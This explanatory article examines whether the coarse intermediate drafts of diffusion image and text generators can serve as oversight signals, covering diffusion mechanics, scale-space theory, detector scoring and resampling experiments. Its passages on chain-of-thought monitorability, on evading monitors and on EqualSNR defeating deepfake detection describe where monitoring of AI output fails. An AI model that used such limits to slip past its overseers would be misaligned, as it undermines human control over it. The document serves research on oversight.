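# Can the Coarse Drafts of Image and Text Generators Be Used for Oversight?

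## Generators that work from coarse to fine, and what overseers want from them

Most programs that turn a written description into an image start from random noise and improve the whole picture over many steps, rather than drawing it patch by patch. The broad layout usually settles well before the fine detail. Some newer image generators and a growing class of language models also build up the entire output in rounds. All of these generators pass through unfinished states, and a state that has the broad structure but not yet the detail is called a coarse draft.

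Oversight here means that a person or program reads something during generation, called an oversight signal, and uses it to allow, stop or redirect the output. Coarse drafts seem like a natural source of such signals. If a violent scene is recognisable after a fifth of the steps, an overseer can act without waiting for the rest. Whether this works depends on whether the outcome is already settled at that point, whether anyone can read it, and whether anyone can still change it. People easily confuse these questions, but they can have different answers at the same moment of the same generation. The mechanics of diffusion models show why.

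### How a diffusion model makes an image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion could produce high-quality images, and their recipe is the easiest one to learn from. Training begins with a real image $x_0$. The training program picks a random step $t$ between 1 and 1000 and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent random number for every pixel value:

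$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, falling from close to 1, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0, where the image is almost all noise. A neural network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and this prediction.

Generation reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the resulting noisy state to the next step.

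The same prediction also gives a shortcut to the end. Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$, with the network's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ in place of the true noise, yields the clean estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

*Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (Wang and Vastola, 2023) points out that an ideal network's clean estimate is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy state, because that guess has the smallest expected squared error. The estimate is therefore an average rather than a preview of the finished image. Early on, a model trained on faces produces something close to a generic face. The estimate sharpens as the noise falls and fewer outcomes remain possible.

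In the noisy state, a complete picture seems to emerge from static, but in the clean estimates of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, Wang and Vastola saw a rough outline from the first step, with finer features filling in later. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation*, use the statistics of natural images to explain why noise hides fine detail before broad structure. In one of Wang and Vastola's examples, a portrait of an aristocrat, a face-like shape came first, then blobs where hair or a hat and the body would go, then colours and coarse facial features. The blob above the face became a hat only after that. An overseer who had confidently labelled it "hair" would have been wrong, however carefully they had looked.

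The formula also shows that an early noisy state contains little of the image. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the noisy state halfway through the steps, against 0.96 for the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the first weight divided by the square of the second, is then about 0.09. After a tenth of the steps, the image's weight is below 0.02. Computing the clean estimate involves dividing by that weight, which magnifies any error in the predicted noise about sixtyfold.

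Papers differ on whether time counts up or down during generation. In the recipe above, it counts down from 1000 to 0. In flow matching, a newer variant that trains the network to predict the direction from noise to image along a straight line, it counts up from 0 to 1. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a warning that $x_0$ denotes the clean image in one notation and the initial noise in the other. Flow matching still allows a clean estimate, which is the current state plus the predicted direction times the remaining distance. From here on, progress means the share of generation steps completed, from 0% (pure noise or an empty text) to 100% (finished). Because progress doesn't measure how much noise has been removed, one model's draft at 30% can be much noisier than another's.

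### Latents, prompts and samplers

Running all those steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. Diffusion runs entirely on latents, and the decoder produces the picture in a single pass at the end. To see a draft from such a model, an overseer has to compute the clean estimate of the latent and decode it. The decoder was trained on latents of real images, which differ from the blurry, half-formed latent of a draft. Yan and colleagues list smoothed textures, degraded edges and garbled small text among the effects of compression, and describe a revival of models that work directly on pixels.

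The prompt enters at every step. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the network turns the prompt into vectors, and each region of the image draws on those vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's influence by guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, reduced to a simple calculation. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

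$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

A larger $w$ increases fidelity but reduces variety. Guidance also pushes a clean estimate computed from $\tilde\epsilon$ towards whatever distinguishes images with this prompt from images in general, so the draft is no longer a plain average over possible outcomes. Some of what an early draft shows may therefore just reflect the prompt.

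The last ingredient is the sampler, the rule for getting from one noisy state to the next. The original sampler adds fresh random noise at each step, so one noisy state can lead to many images. When Ho, Jain and Abbeel completed the same noisy state several times, the resulting faces shared only large-scale features if the state was early, and differed only in fine detail if it was late. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works without the fresh noise. Their sampler first computes the clean estimate, then mixes it with the predicted noise to reach the next, less noisy state, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the result.

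That case shows that the three questions can have different answers. With a deterministic sampler, the outcome is settled at 0% progress if nobody interferes. Nobody can read it from the draft at that point, because the draft is a generic blur. An operator can still change it by swapping the prompt or disturbing the noisy state midway.

Song and colleagues mainly wanted speed, and their sampler produced good images 10 to 50 times faster by skipping steps. With fewer steps, an overseer also has fewer chances to inspect an image while it is being generated.

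### Cascades, next-scale models and text diffusion

In a cascade, the coarse stage is a separate model. Ho, Saharia and colleagues (2021), in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation*, trained one diffusion model to produce a small image and trained others separately to enlarge it. Google's Imagen (*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, 2022) goes from 64×64 pixels to 256×256 and then to 1024×1024. This is the most convenient arrangement for an overseer, because a complete, noise-free thumbnail exists before the stages that need the most compute begin. But the thumbnail does not fully determine the final image. During training, designers add noise or blur to the small images so that the enlarging models learn to cope with flaws in them. A model trained this way may keep the layout but change small features.

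Next-scale models don't use noise. They represent an image as tokens, which are entries from a fixed codebook of visual building blocks. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had a model predict a 1×1 map of tokens first, then a series of larger maps. Each map depends on all the smaller ones, and the model produces all the tokens within a map at once. *Next-Dense-Stride Prediction for Multimodal Autoregressive Visual Modeling* (2026) describes how each new map encodes what the earlier maps left out, and how the program enlarges the maps to a common size, adds them up and decodes the sum in a single pass. Decoding the sum before all the maps have been added would give a draft. In the models that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, a 512×512 image takes ten scales, and the early ones establish the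 layout. Each scale counts as 10% progress, although the last few contain most of the tokens and so require most of the work.

Ordinary language models write from left to right, whereas a text diffusion model fills in many positions over repeated steps, in any order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which starts from a response made entirely of mask tokens. At each step it predicts every masked token at once, keeps its most confident predictions and masks the others again. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the same loop, in which the share of masked tokens shrinks until none remain.

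Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses random words where LLaDA has masks. It works on a canvas, a block of up to 256 token positions that initially hold random tokens. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), each step reads the whole canvas, keeps the confident predictions and replaces the rest with fresh random tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) states that later steps can still revise the tokens that were kept. The model commits the canvas to the history only when it is finished, then goes on to the next block. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) retains this procedure in its faster variant. An overseer can therefore read finished text between blocks, just as with any other language model, but what happens inside a canvas remains an open problem.

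In text models, the counterpart to the clean estimate is the model's current predictions for all positions, including those about to return to noise. The model assigns probabilities to each position separately, so the most likely choices may not fit together. If "yes, it is" and "no, it isn't" are both likely answers, the draft can read "yes, it isn't". Most people recognise the blur of an averaged image as uncertainty, but a garbled sentence can look like a definite statement.

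### Where an overseer can look

The obvious place for overseers to look is the visible draft, which may be the decoded clean estimate, the thumbnail of a cascade, or the words on a canvas. People can inspect it without special training, and existing classifiers can process it, although most of them were trained on finished outputs.

The raw noisy state is harder for overseers to use. For much of the process it looks like static to a person, and an off-the-shelf image classifier does little better at interpreting it. Ho and Salimans note that a classifier for noisy states must be trained on noisy data, which generally rules out using a ready-made one.

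Overseers can also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a prediction. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to test what information the activations hold. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how strongly the words for a given concept feed into each layer, scale and image position of next-scale models. They found that concepts first emerge at certain coarse scales and in few positions. When they substituted neutral wording at only the highest-scoring positions, the concept tended to disappear while most of the scene remained. The scores therefore identify positions that help cause the concept to appear. Reading activations requires access to the model's inner workings, which a developer has but an outside customer usually lacks.

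For a standard image diffusion model, the clean estimate and the activations are both computed from the noisy state, the prompt and the step number. They can make information about the outcome easier to read, but they can't add any that those inputs lack. Because activations contain the prompt in processed form, a probe that seems to detect violence 5% of the way through generation may have detected only the word "stabbing" in the prompt.

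With text, the visible draft can also be incomplete. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains that the model passes both the tokens on the canvas and a vector of numbers for each position, derived from the previous predictions, from one step to the next. Someone who reads only the words misses the information in the vectors.

### What a useful signal needs

For text, the question grew out of an existing safety practice. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of intended misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits its usefulness into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A language model graded the reasoning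 of five models on hard problems they had solved. Average legibility ranged from 97% to nearly 100%, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. These figures describe default behaviour, not the behaviour of a model trying to evade its monitor. The paper also warns that a change of architecture could end the practice. When Google presented Gemini Diffusion, an experimental text diffusion model, in May 2025, people interested in AI safety promptly asked whether monitoring would still work or whether the intermediate states would be too incoherent. A text diffusion model can still write out its reasoning, but it need not do so before writing the answer.

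A draft used for oversight must, first of all, be informative early enough for its purpose. An operator can discard an image at 90% progress as well as at 10%, and checking earlier saves only computing time. To redirect the generator, however, the operator needs a warning while the relevant feature can still change, so a signal that becomes reliable only after the composition has set is of little use for redirecting.

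A monitor may check many drafts of the same output, which makes accuracy harder to achieve than a single test suggests. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent checks have an 18% chance of at least one. Successive drafts resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 1%.

The signal should also add information beyond what the prompt provides. Checking the prompt takes almost no compute and happens before the first step. In-generation detection, which classifies an output as unsafe from an unfinished state, is useful when a harmless-looking prompt leads to an unsafe image or a suspicious prompt leads to a harmless one. A good test is to hold the prompt constant and vary the starting noise. If the detector still separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones, it must be using information from the draft.

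### How researchers score a signal

The studies in later sections report their results in a few standard measures. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 generations are unsafe, and a detector flags 80 generations, 40 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that really are unsafe | 50% |
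| Recall | Share of unsafe outputs that the detector flags | 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, high only if both are | 0.62 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random unsafe output gets a higher score than a random safe one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Needs the detector's scores |
| Overlap | Area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area that either covers | Applies to questions of place |

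Accuracy makes detectors look better than they are when unsafe outputs are rare. A program that never flags anything would also score 95% here. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common unsafe outputs are. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to the burden of false alarms. A detector that catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones looks strong on most benchmarks. But if one generation in a thousand is unsafe, then among 100,000 generations it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so under 2% of the outputs it flags are unsafe.

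## Theory: what a coarse version of an image can and cannot tell

Decades before diffusion models, computer vision researchers worked out what blurring preserves in an image. Their theory sets an upper limit on what an overseer can learn from a coarse draft. Combined with the statistics of photographs, it also explains why most diffusion models produce broad shapes first.

### Blurring as a family of scales

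A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. A narrow curve removes film grain, and a wide one removes everything except a few patches of light and dark. In *Scale-Space Filtering*, Witkin (1983) proposed using every width instead of choosing one. He applied the method to one-dimensional signals, such as the brightness along a single line of a picture. Stacking all the smoothed versions, from finest to coarsest, gives the scale-space of the signal.

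Witkin then followed the signal's inflection points, which often mark edges, through the stack. As the blur decreases, new points appear in pairs, but existing ones don't vanish, so anything visible in a coarse version can be traced down to a place in the original. Blurring also shifts and flattens the features that survive it, so Witkin used the coarse scale to identify a feature and the fine scale to locate it. An overseer looking at an unfinished image has only the coarse scale, and so can't be sure where a feature is even when it is real. More encouragingly, Witkin noticed that features which survive a wide range of blurs "tend to leap out at the eye".

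Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, extended the idea to two dimensions and built it on a principle called causality: every feature at a coarse scale must have a cause at a finer scale. The reverse need not hold, since fine features may disappear. Koenderink added the assumption that the blur treats all positions and directions alike, and showed that only one family of blurs qualifies. If $L(x,y,t)$ is the brightness at a point after blurring to scale $t$, it must obey the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads through a metal plate:

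$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial y^2}$$

Its solution is the Gaussian blur. Other kinds of smoothing, such as averaging over square blocks, can create stripes or spots that were not in the original. Lindeberg (1996), in *Scale-Space*, illustrates Gaussian blurring with a photograph of a desk. After a little blurring, the buttons of a keyboard stand out as separate dark blobs, and with more blurring they merge into a single blob, the keyboard.

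However, causality does not stop the number of light and dark blobs in an image from rising as the blur increases. Koenderink thought it did, and he was right for one-dimensional signals. But according to *The Relevance of Non-generic Events in Scale Space Models* (2002), the mathematician James Damon proved that new blobs are to be expected in typical images. For example, an image might show a bright lamp and a dimmer one, joined by a thin glowing wire that gets steadily brighter towards the bright lamp. In the sharp image the dim lamp is not a separate peak, because the brightness keeps rising from it along the wire. Blurring wipes out the thin wire first, and the dim lamp becomes a separate blob. A coarse view can therefore show two objects where the full image has one connected object. In two dimensions, more blurring still never makes a bright peak brighter or a dark one darker, a rule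 that Lindeberg calls non-enhancement.

Another weakness of a coarse draft is that it is not a blurred copy of the finished image. The clean estimate is an average of possible images, so if a figure could end up on the left or the right, the estimate can show two faint figures even though the finished image may contain only one. Causality protects an overseer against this kind of error only to the extent that the draft resembles a true blur of the finished image.

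Whether anyone can undo a blur depends on precision. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency $k$, the number of full light-dark cycles across the image. Blurring by the diffusion equation shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on $k^2$, so a blur that leaves 90% of a wave with $k=1$ leaves $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of a wave with $k=10$. In principle that trace is enough to restore the wave, but Rissanen and colleagues point out that exact reversal would require infinite numerical precision, and any noise added to the blurred image makes it impossible. Koenderink had used geometry to reach a similar conclusion, that projecting a blurred image back to a finer scale leaves blank regions, which need extra information to fill.

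Rissanen and colleagues based an image generator on that gap. It starts from an almost flat patch of colour and reverses the blur in small steps, adding a little random noise each time. The network supplies plausible details, and the noise lets one blurred image become many different sharp ones.

### A coarse image plus its details

In 1983, Peter Burt and Edward Adelson introduced the Laplacian pyramid, a practical way to separate an image into scales. A program blurs the image and keeps every second pixel in each direction to make a copy half as wide. It enlarges the copy to the original size, subtracts it from the original and stores the difference as the detail. Then it repeats the procedure on the small copy. Adding the details back, level by level, recovers the original exactly.

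A pyramid takes up only about a third more space than the image. Koenderink calculated that sampling the full scale-space to an accuracy of 1% would take about seven times as many values as the image has. He therefore considered pyramids too coarse, but admitted that the algorithms built on them were powerful.

Stéphane Mallat's multiresolution analysis, from the late 1980s, removed even the extra third by using wavelets, short wave patterns that each respond to one scale and place. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels. Take a block with the values 10 and 12 in the top row and 14 and 20 in the bottom row. Half the sum of the four values is 28, which is the coarse part. Half the difference between the row sums is −6, between the column sums −4, and between the diagonal sums 2. These four numbers determine the four pixels exactly. A uniform grey block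 with the value 14 also has a coarse part of 28, so the coarse part alone does not determine the pixels.

Because the conversion loses nothing, the probability of an image can be split in the same way. Write $c_j$ for the image after $j$ rounds of coarsening and $d_j$ for the details that turn $c_j$ back into $c_{j-1}$. With $J$ rounds in total, the probability of the full image $x$ is

$$p(x) = p(c_J)\; p(d_J \mid c_J)\; p(d_{J-1} \mid c_{J-1}) \cdots p(d_1 \mid c_1)$$

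The first factor is the probability of the coarsest version. Each later factor is the probability of a set of details, given everything coarser. Cascades and next-scale models generate images in roughly this order, one factor at a time.

For a monitor that sees only the coarse part $c$, the most that any method can deliver is the probability

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid c) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the image made of } c \text{ and } d \text{ is unsafe}]$$

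Here $d$ stands for all the missing details, and the bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a draft shows a person holding something long and thin, and that 30% of the images this generator makes from such a draft show a rifle and the rest an umbrella. A perfect monitor reports a 30% chance of a rifle. A larger classifier or a more careful reviewer can't improve on that, because the draft is the same whether the final image shows a rifle or an umbrella. An operator who stops every such generation is wrong 70% of the time, while one who stops none lets every rifle through.

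The limit therefore depends on the question an overseer asks. A blurred image that looks like a beach nearly always shows a beach, but blurred lettering on a small sign could spell almost anything. The probabilities also depend on the generator and the prompt. For example, the umbrella is more likely if the prompt mentions rain.

### Why diffusion works from coarse to fine

Diffusion models generate broad shapes before fine texture, although nothing in the method specifies this order. Training adds independent noise of the same strength to every pixel, so the noise has equal power at every spatial frequency. The power of a photograph falls roughly as $1/k^2$ with spatial frequency $k$, as Rissanen and colleagues note, so broad shapes contribute much more to the image than fine texture does. On average, the powers of image and noise add. As the noise grows, it therefore obscures the finest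 detail first, where the image has the least power. Generation runs this process in reverse.

Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write the signal-to-noise ratio of each frequency separately:

$$s_t(k) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, C_k$$

The fraction is the overall signal-to-noise ratio at step $t$, and $C_k$ measures how much the wave with frequency $k$ varies across the training images. For example, suppose $C_k = 10{,}000/k^2$ in units of the noise, and we call a wave visible if its own signal-to-noise ratio is at least 1. The highest visible frequency is then 100 times the square root of the overall ratio.

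| Overall signal-to-noise ratio | Highest visible frequency | Narrowest visible stripe in an image 512 pixels wide | Progress on the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 256 pixels | about 5% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 26 pixels | about 33% |
| 1 | 100 | 3 pixels | about 74% |

A hundredfold rise in the ratio makes the visible detail only ten times finer. In this example, an overseer could make out the rough position of a large figure almost at once, but could not see features ten pixels wide, such as the eyes of someone standing a little way off, until nearly 50% progress.

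The figure of 10,000 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the true value depends on the images and their size. If an image's width and height double, each broad shape covers four times as many pixels, so the noise averages out better and the shape becomes visible at a quarter of the ratio. A threshold tuned on small images will therefore be wrong for large ones. The difference between frequencies is large in real data too. At the first noising step of a standard process, Falck and colleagues measured a ratio of about 40 decibels for the lowest frequencies and 5 for the highest, a difference of roughly 3,000 to 1.

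Visibility also declines gradually as frequency rises. If the waves in an image varied independently and followed bell curves, the best clean estimate would multiply each wave by $s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is its signal-to-noise ratio. This factor is nine tenths at a third of the highest visible frequency, one half at the highest visible frequency, and one tenth at three times that frequency. The multiplication would act as a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad, slowly varying parts of an image and removes the fine detail.

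Trained networks do better than this, because the waves in real images are not independent. A network that detects a face-shaped blob can add eyes in the usual place before any trace of them has emerged from the noise. These eyes are a guess based on other faces, so an overseer should trust them less than the outline, even if they look just as sharp.

The statistics of photographs need not carry over to latents. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested for the coarse-to-fine order in the latents of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 2,600 prompts and 50 steps per image. The lowest fifth of the frequency spectrum, which they counted as low frequency, recovered faster during generation than the rest. In one of their examples, the image regions that responded to each word of the prompt already had the shape of the object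 20% of the way through generation. The coarse-to-fine order thus holds for latents as well, at least in this model, but it is an order of spatial frequencies, and low frequency is not the same as high-level meaning.

### A scale-space of distributions

Noising an image and blurring it both destroy fine detail first. *Generalised Diffusion Probabilistic Scale-Spaces* (Peter, 2023) examines how far scale-space theory's guarantees about blurring carry over to diffusion. Diffusion forms a scale-space, but its members are probability distributions over images, not single images. The finest scale is the distribution of the training images, and each later scale is the distribution of noisy states after a given number of steps.

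Peter proved that several of the classical properties hold for this sequence. A coarse scale can be reached directly from the start or by way of any scale in between, with the same result. Information about the original also declines steadily. The measure is the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about the noisy state $x_t$ for someone who knows the clean image $x_0$. For the standard process and an image of $n$ pixel values, it is

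$$H(x_t \mid x_0) = \frac{n}{2}\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$$

It rises at every step because $\bar\alpha_t$ falls. The two theories differ in where the process ends, since repeated blurring leaves a flat image and diffusion leaves pure noise.

This change from images to distributions removes the guarantee most useful to an overseer, which is that every patch of light in a blurred image comes from the original. A patch of light in a noisy state may be an accident of the noise. The orderly loss of information holds for the whole population of images, so an overseer can infer little from it about the one being generated.

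Uncertainty about the finished image, measured as entropy, falls on average as generation proceeds. Peter cites earlier work showing this for the reverse process, in which each step draws fresh random noise. A particular generation can still become less predictable for a while, for example when a vague shape that looked like a dog starts to look equally like a wolf.

One of Peter's results also shows where the coarse-to-fine order comes from. The noising process treats each pixel separately, regardless of its position. If someone scrambled the pixels of every training image in the same way, the noising would proceed exactly as before, although nobody could recognise a broad shape in the result. The order comes from combining noise that is spread evenly across frequencies with photographs, whose spectrum is uneven, and a designer can change the noise.

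### Noising all frequencies equally

Falck and colleagues did change it, for reasons unrelated to oversight. They suspected that standard diffusion handles fine detail badly because it destroys the detail in too few steps. Each generation step models the slightly less noisy state as a bell curve, which is a good approximation only if the step adds little noise relative to the signal. They measured this approximation failing at high frequencies, where the signal is weak.

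Their alternative, EqualSNR, measures the variance $C_k$ of each frequency across the training images and adds noise with variance proportional to it. $C_k$ then cancels in the formula for $s_t(k)$, so at any given step all frequencies have the same signal-to-noise ratio. Broad shapes and fine texture therefore fade together during training and emerge together during generation.

The experiments used the same type of network for both processes and three sets of images: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects, 32 pixels wide), CelebA (faces, 64 pixels) and LSUN Church (church buildings, 128 pixels). For a fair comparison, Falck and colleagues adjusted one process in each pair so that the average ratio across frequencies was the same at every step. They did this in both directions, once fitting EqualSNR to the standard schedule and once the other way round. The score is the Fréchet inception distance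 (FID), which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones in the eyes of an image-recognition network. Lower is better. With 1,000 steps, the results were:

| Comparison | Process | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | LSUN Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EqualSNR fitted to the standard schedule | Standard | 17.70 | 8.62 | 23.22 |
| | EqualSNR | 15.73 | 8.56 | 19.80 |
| Standard fitted to the EqualSNR schedule | Standard | 13.85 | 6.59 | 20.09 |
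| | EqualSNR | 13.63 | 10.37 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues describe the two processes as on a par, which is fair overall, but the scores are mixed. EqualSNR scored better in all three tests of the first comparison, though only narrowly in one. In the second, it scored clearly worse on faces and churches, and standard diffusion has the best score for faces by a wide margin. EqualSNR looked stronger with only 50 steps, scoring 19.42 on churches in the first comparison against 29.36 for the standard process. The largest images were 128 pixels wide, far smaller than those from commercial generators, so these scores don't show that equal noising would work as well at full size.

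Falck and colleagues' results with EqualSNR show that good images don't require a coarse-first order. A developer could adopt a method like EqualSNR for speed or better texture and change the early drafts as a side effect. In standard diffusion, an overseer can blur a noisy state to bring out the layout, because blurring removes more noise than signal. Under EqualSNR, the noise has the same spectrum as the images, so blurring doesn't help. Falck and colleagues measured the quality of finished images but did not test how early a person or a classifier could recognise the subject, so we don't know how much harder oversight would be.

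Equal noising also weakens one check on finished images. Falck and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell generated CIFAR-10 images from real ones using two numbers that summarise the finest quarter of the frequencies. It was right 65% of the time for standard diffusion but only 52% for EqualSNR, which is close to guessing. They warn that EqualSNR could make deepfakes harder to detect.

Generating images in the opposite order, with details first and layout last, has so far failed. Falck and colleagues tried several noise schedules and up to 10,000 steps, but the network never learned to produce proper images. They stress that this doesn't prove it impossible. If it is impossible, an overseer may still have to deal with generators that have no coarse stage, but probably not with ones that settle the details before the layout.

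Developers also have reasons to keep the usual coarse-first order. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FREPix*, built a generator that splits each image with a Haar wavelet and gives the coarse part and the details separate noise schedules. They trained versions that differed only in these schedules and compared them on 256-pixel images. The best version put the coarse part slightly ahead, with about 52% of the image's weight in the coarse part and 48% in the details halfway through. Its FID was 13.85, against 14.74 with identical schedules. Putting the details ahead, at about 53% to 47%, worsened the FID to 15.72.

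These shifts are small, and the design favours the usual order anyway, because in every version the network predicts the coarse part first and uses that prediction to fill in the details. At each step, the first half of the network outputs its current estimate of the clean coarse part, which amounts to a picture of half the width and height. An overseer could inspect this picture without running a separate decoder.

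## Theory and resampling experiments: when the content is decided

The spectral account explains when a wave of a given width emerges from the noise, but not when an image becomes a picture of a dog rather than a wolf. To find that out, researchers use a resampling test, also known as a forward-backward experiment. They take a finished image, add noise up to a chosen level, let the model generate new images from there, and check which features of the original survive. The noisy image already contained enough information to determine the subject if nearly all the new images show a dog, but not if they show many different animals. Repeating the test at many noise levels shows roughly when each feature is settled.

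In a variant of the test, researchers pause a generation and restart it several times from the saved state. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) points out that adding noise to a finished image instead requires no record of how the image was made. It also works with a deterministic sampler, whose restarts from a saved state would all end in the same image. With a perfect model and a random sampler, both versions give the same result on average, because such a sampler is statistically the noising process run backwards.

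### The class changes abruptly

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran the test on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Their diffusion model used no prompt that could steer the regenerated image towards the original class. They compared each original with its regenerated version at each layer of an image-recognition network. Its early layers respond to local features like edges and textures, and its last layer scores the classes.

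With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. After about half of the 1,000 noising steps, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply. Similarity in the early layers declined gradually over the whole range, and after that drop it was higher than in any other layers. Low-level features therefore persisted after the class changed. In one example, a dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears. In another, a car became a sofa whose armrests took on the shape of the headlights.

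This partly contradicts Ho, Jain and Abbeel, who concluded from pictures of faces that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. It also complicates oversight, because before about 50% progress in this model, a draft can contain real details of the finished image while its subject is still undecided. An overseer who makes out black spots on orange, for example, has learned a real detail but can't yet tell whether the image will show a leopard or a butterfly.

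A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), instead located the transition by dividing each image into a 7×7 grid and measuring which patches changed together. The changes came in small clusters at most noise levels, but in large blocks at a level corresponding to 30–40% progress, as they would if whole objects were being swapped. A masked diffusion model for text behaved similarly on passages of 128 tokens. Changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven to eight tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were masked, which is 40% progress.

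The timing differs a lot between models. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two diffusion transformers, which use the same kind of network as language models. The class settled at about 50% progress in DiT-XL, a research model from Facebook, but very close to pure noise in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models settle the class earlier, but they have not tested this on more models, and other differences between the two could explain the result. The Stable Diffusion 3 images were twice as wide, which makes broad shapes visible through more noise. The models also measure time differently, so the halfway state of DiT-XL is about as noisy as the state 77% of the way to pure noise in Stable Diffusion 3.

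In both models, the average pixel error of the regenerated images rose smoothly with the noise, even where the class flipped. A program that tracked only how much the pixels were changing would not detect when the subject settled.

### Why the class can flip while details survive

To explain the abrupt change, Sclocchi and colleagues use artificial, tree-structured data. A class label at the top produces $s$ parts, each part produces $s$ smaller parts, and so on for $L$ levels, down to a row of visible symbols. Each level has $v$ possible symbols, and each symbol can produce any of $m$ strings of $s$ symbols on the level below. Two different symbols never produce the same string, so an observer who sees all the visible symbols clearly can always infer the class. But the strings they produce can have some symbols in common, just as a leopard and a wolf can have similar ears.

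The $v$ symbols account for $mv$ of the $v^s$ possible strings, so the permitted share is $f = m/v^{s-1}$. When $f$ is small, the data are redundant, so if one symbol in a string is hard to make out, its neighbours rule out most of the alternatives.

Noise makes the visible symbols uncertain. Let $p$ be the probability that an ideal observer, who knows all the rules, gives to the correct value of each. Taken separately, all $s$ symbols in a string are then correct with probability $q = p^s$. Of the $mv-1$ other permitted strings, a share $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ come from the same symbol one level up. Averaged over random choices of the rules, the observer's probability for the correct symbol on that level is

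$$p' = \frac{q + r f\,(1-q)}{q + f\,(1-q)}$$

Sclocchi and colleagues ran simulations with ten levels and $v=32$, $m=8$ and $s=2$, which makes $f$ a quarter. With these values, an observer who starts at $p=0.40$ reaches 0.45 after one level, 0.70 after four and 0.99 at the top. An observer who starts at $p=0.20$ falls to 0.17 after one level, 0.06 after four and 0.03 at the top, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. The dividing line is at about 0.29. Small differences on either side of it grow from level to level, so a slight increase in noise can turn near-certainty about the class into a guess.

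Nothing amplifies the uncertainty at the bottom of the tree in this way. At $p=0.20$ the class is lost, but each visible symbol keeps its original value at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 3% by chance. So a regenerated output of a new class will keep some of the old details, as the jaguar did.

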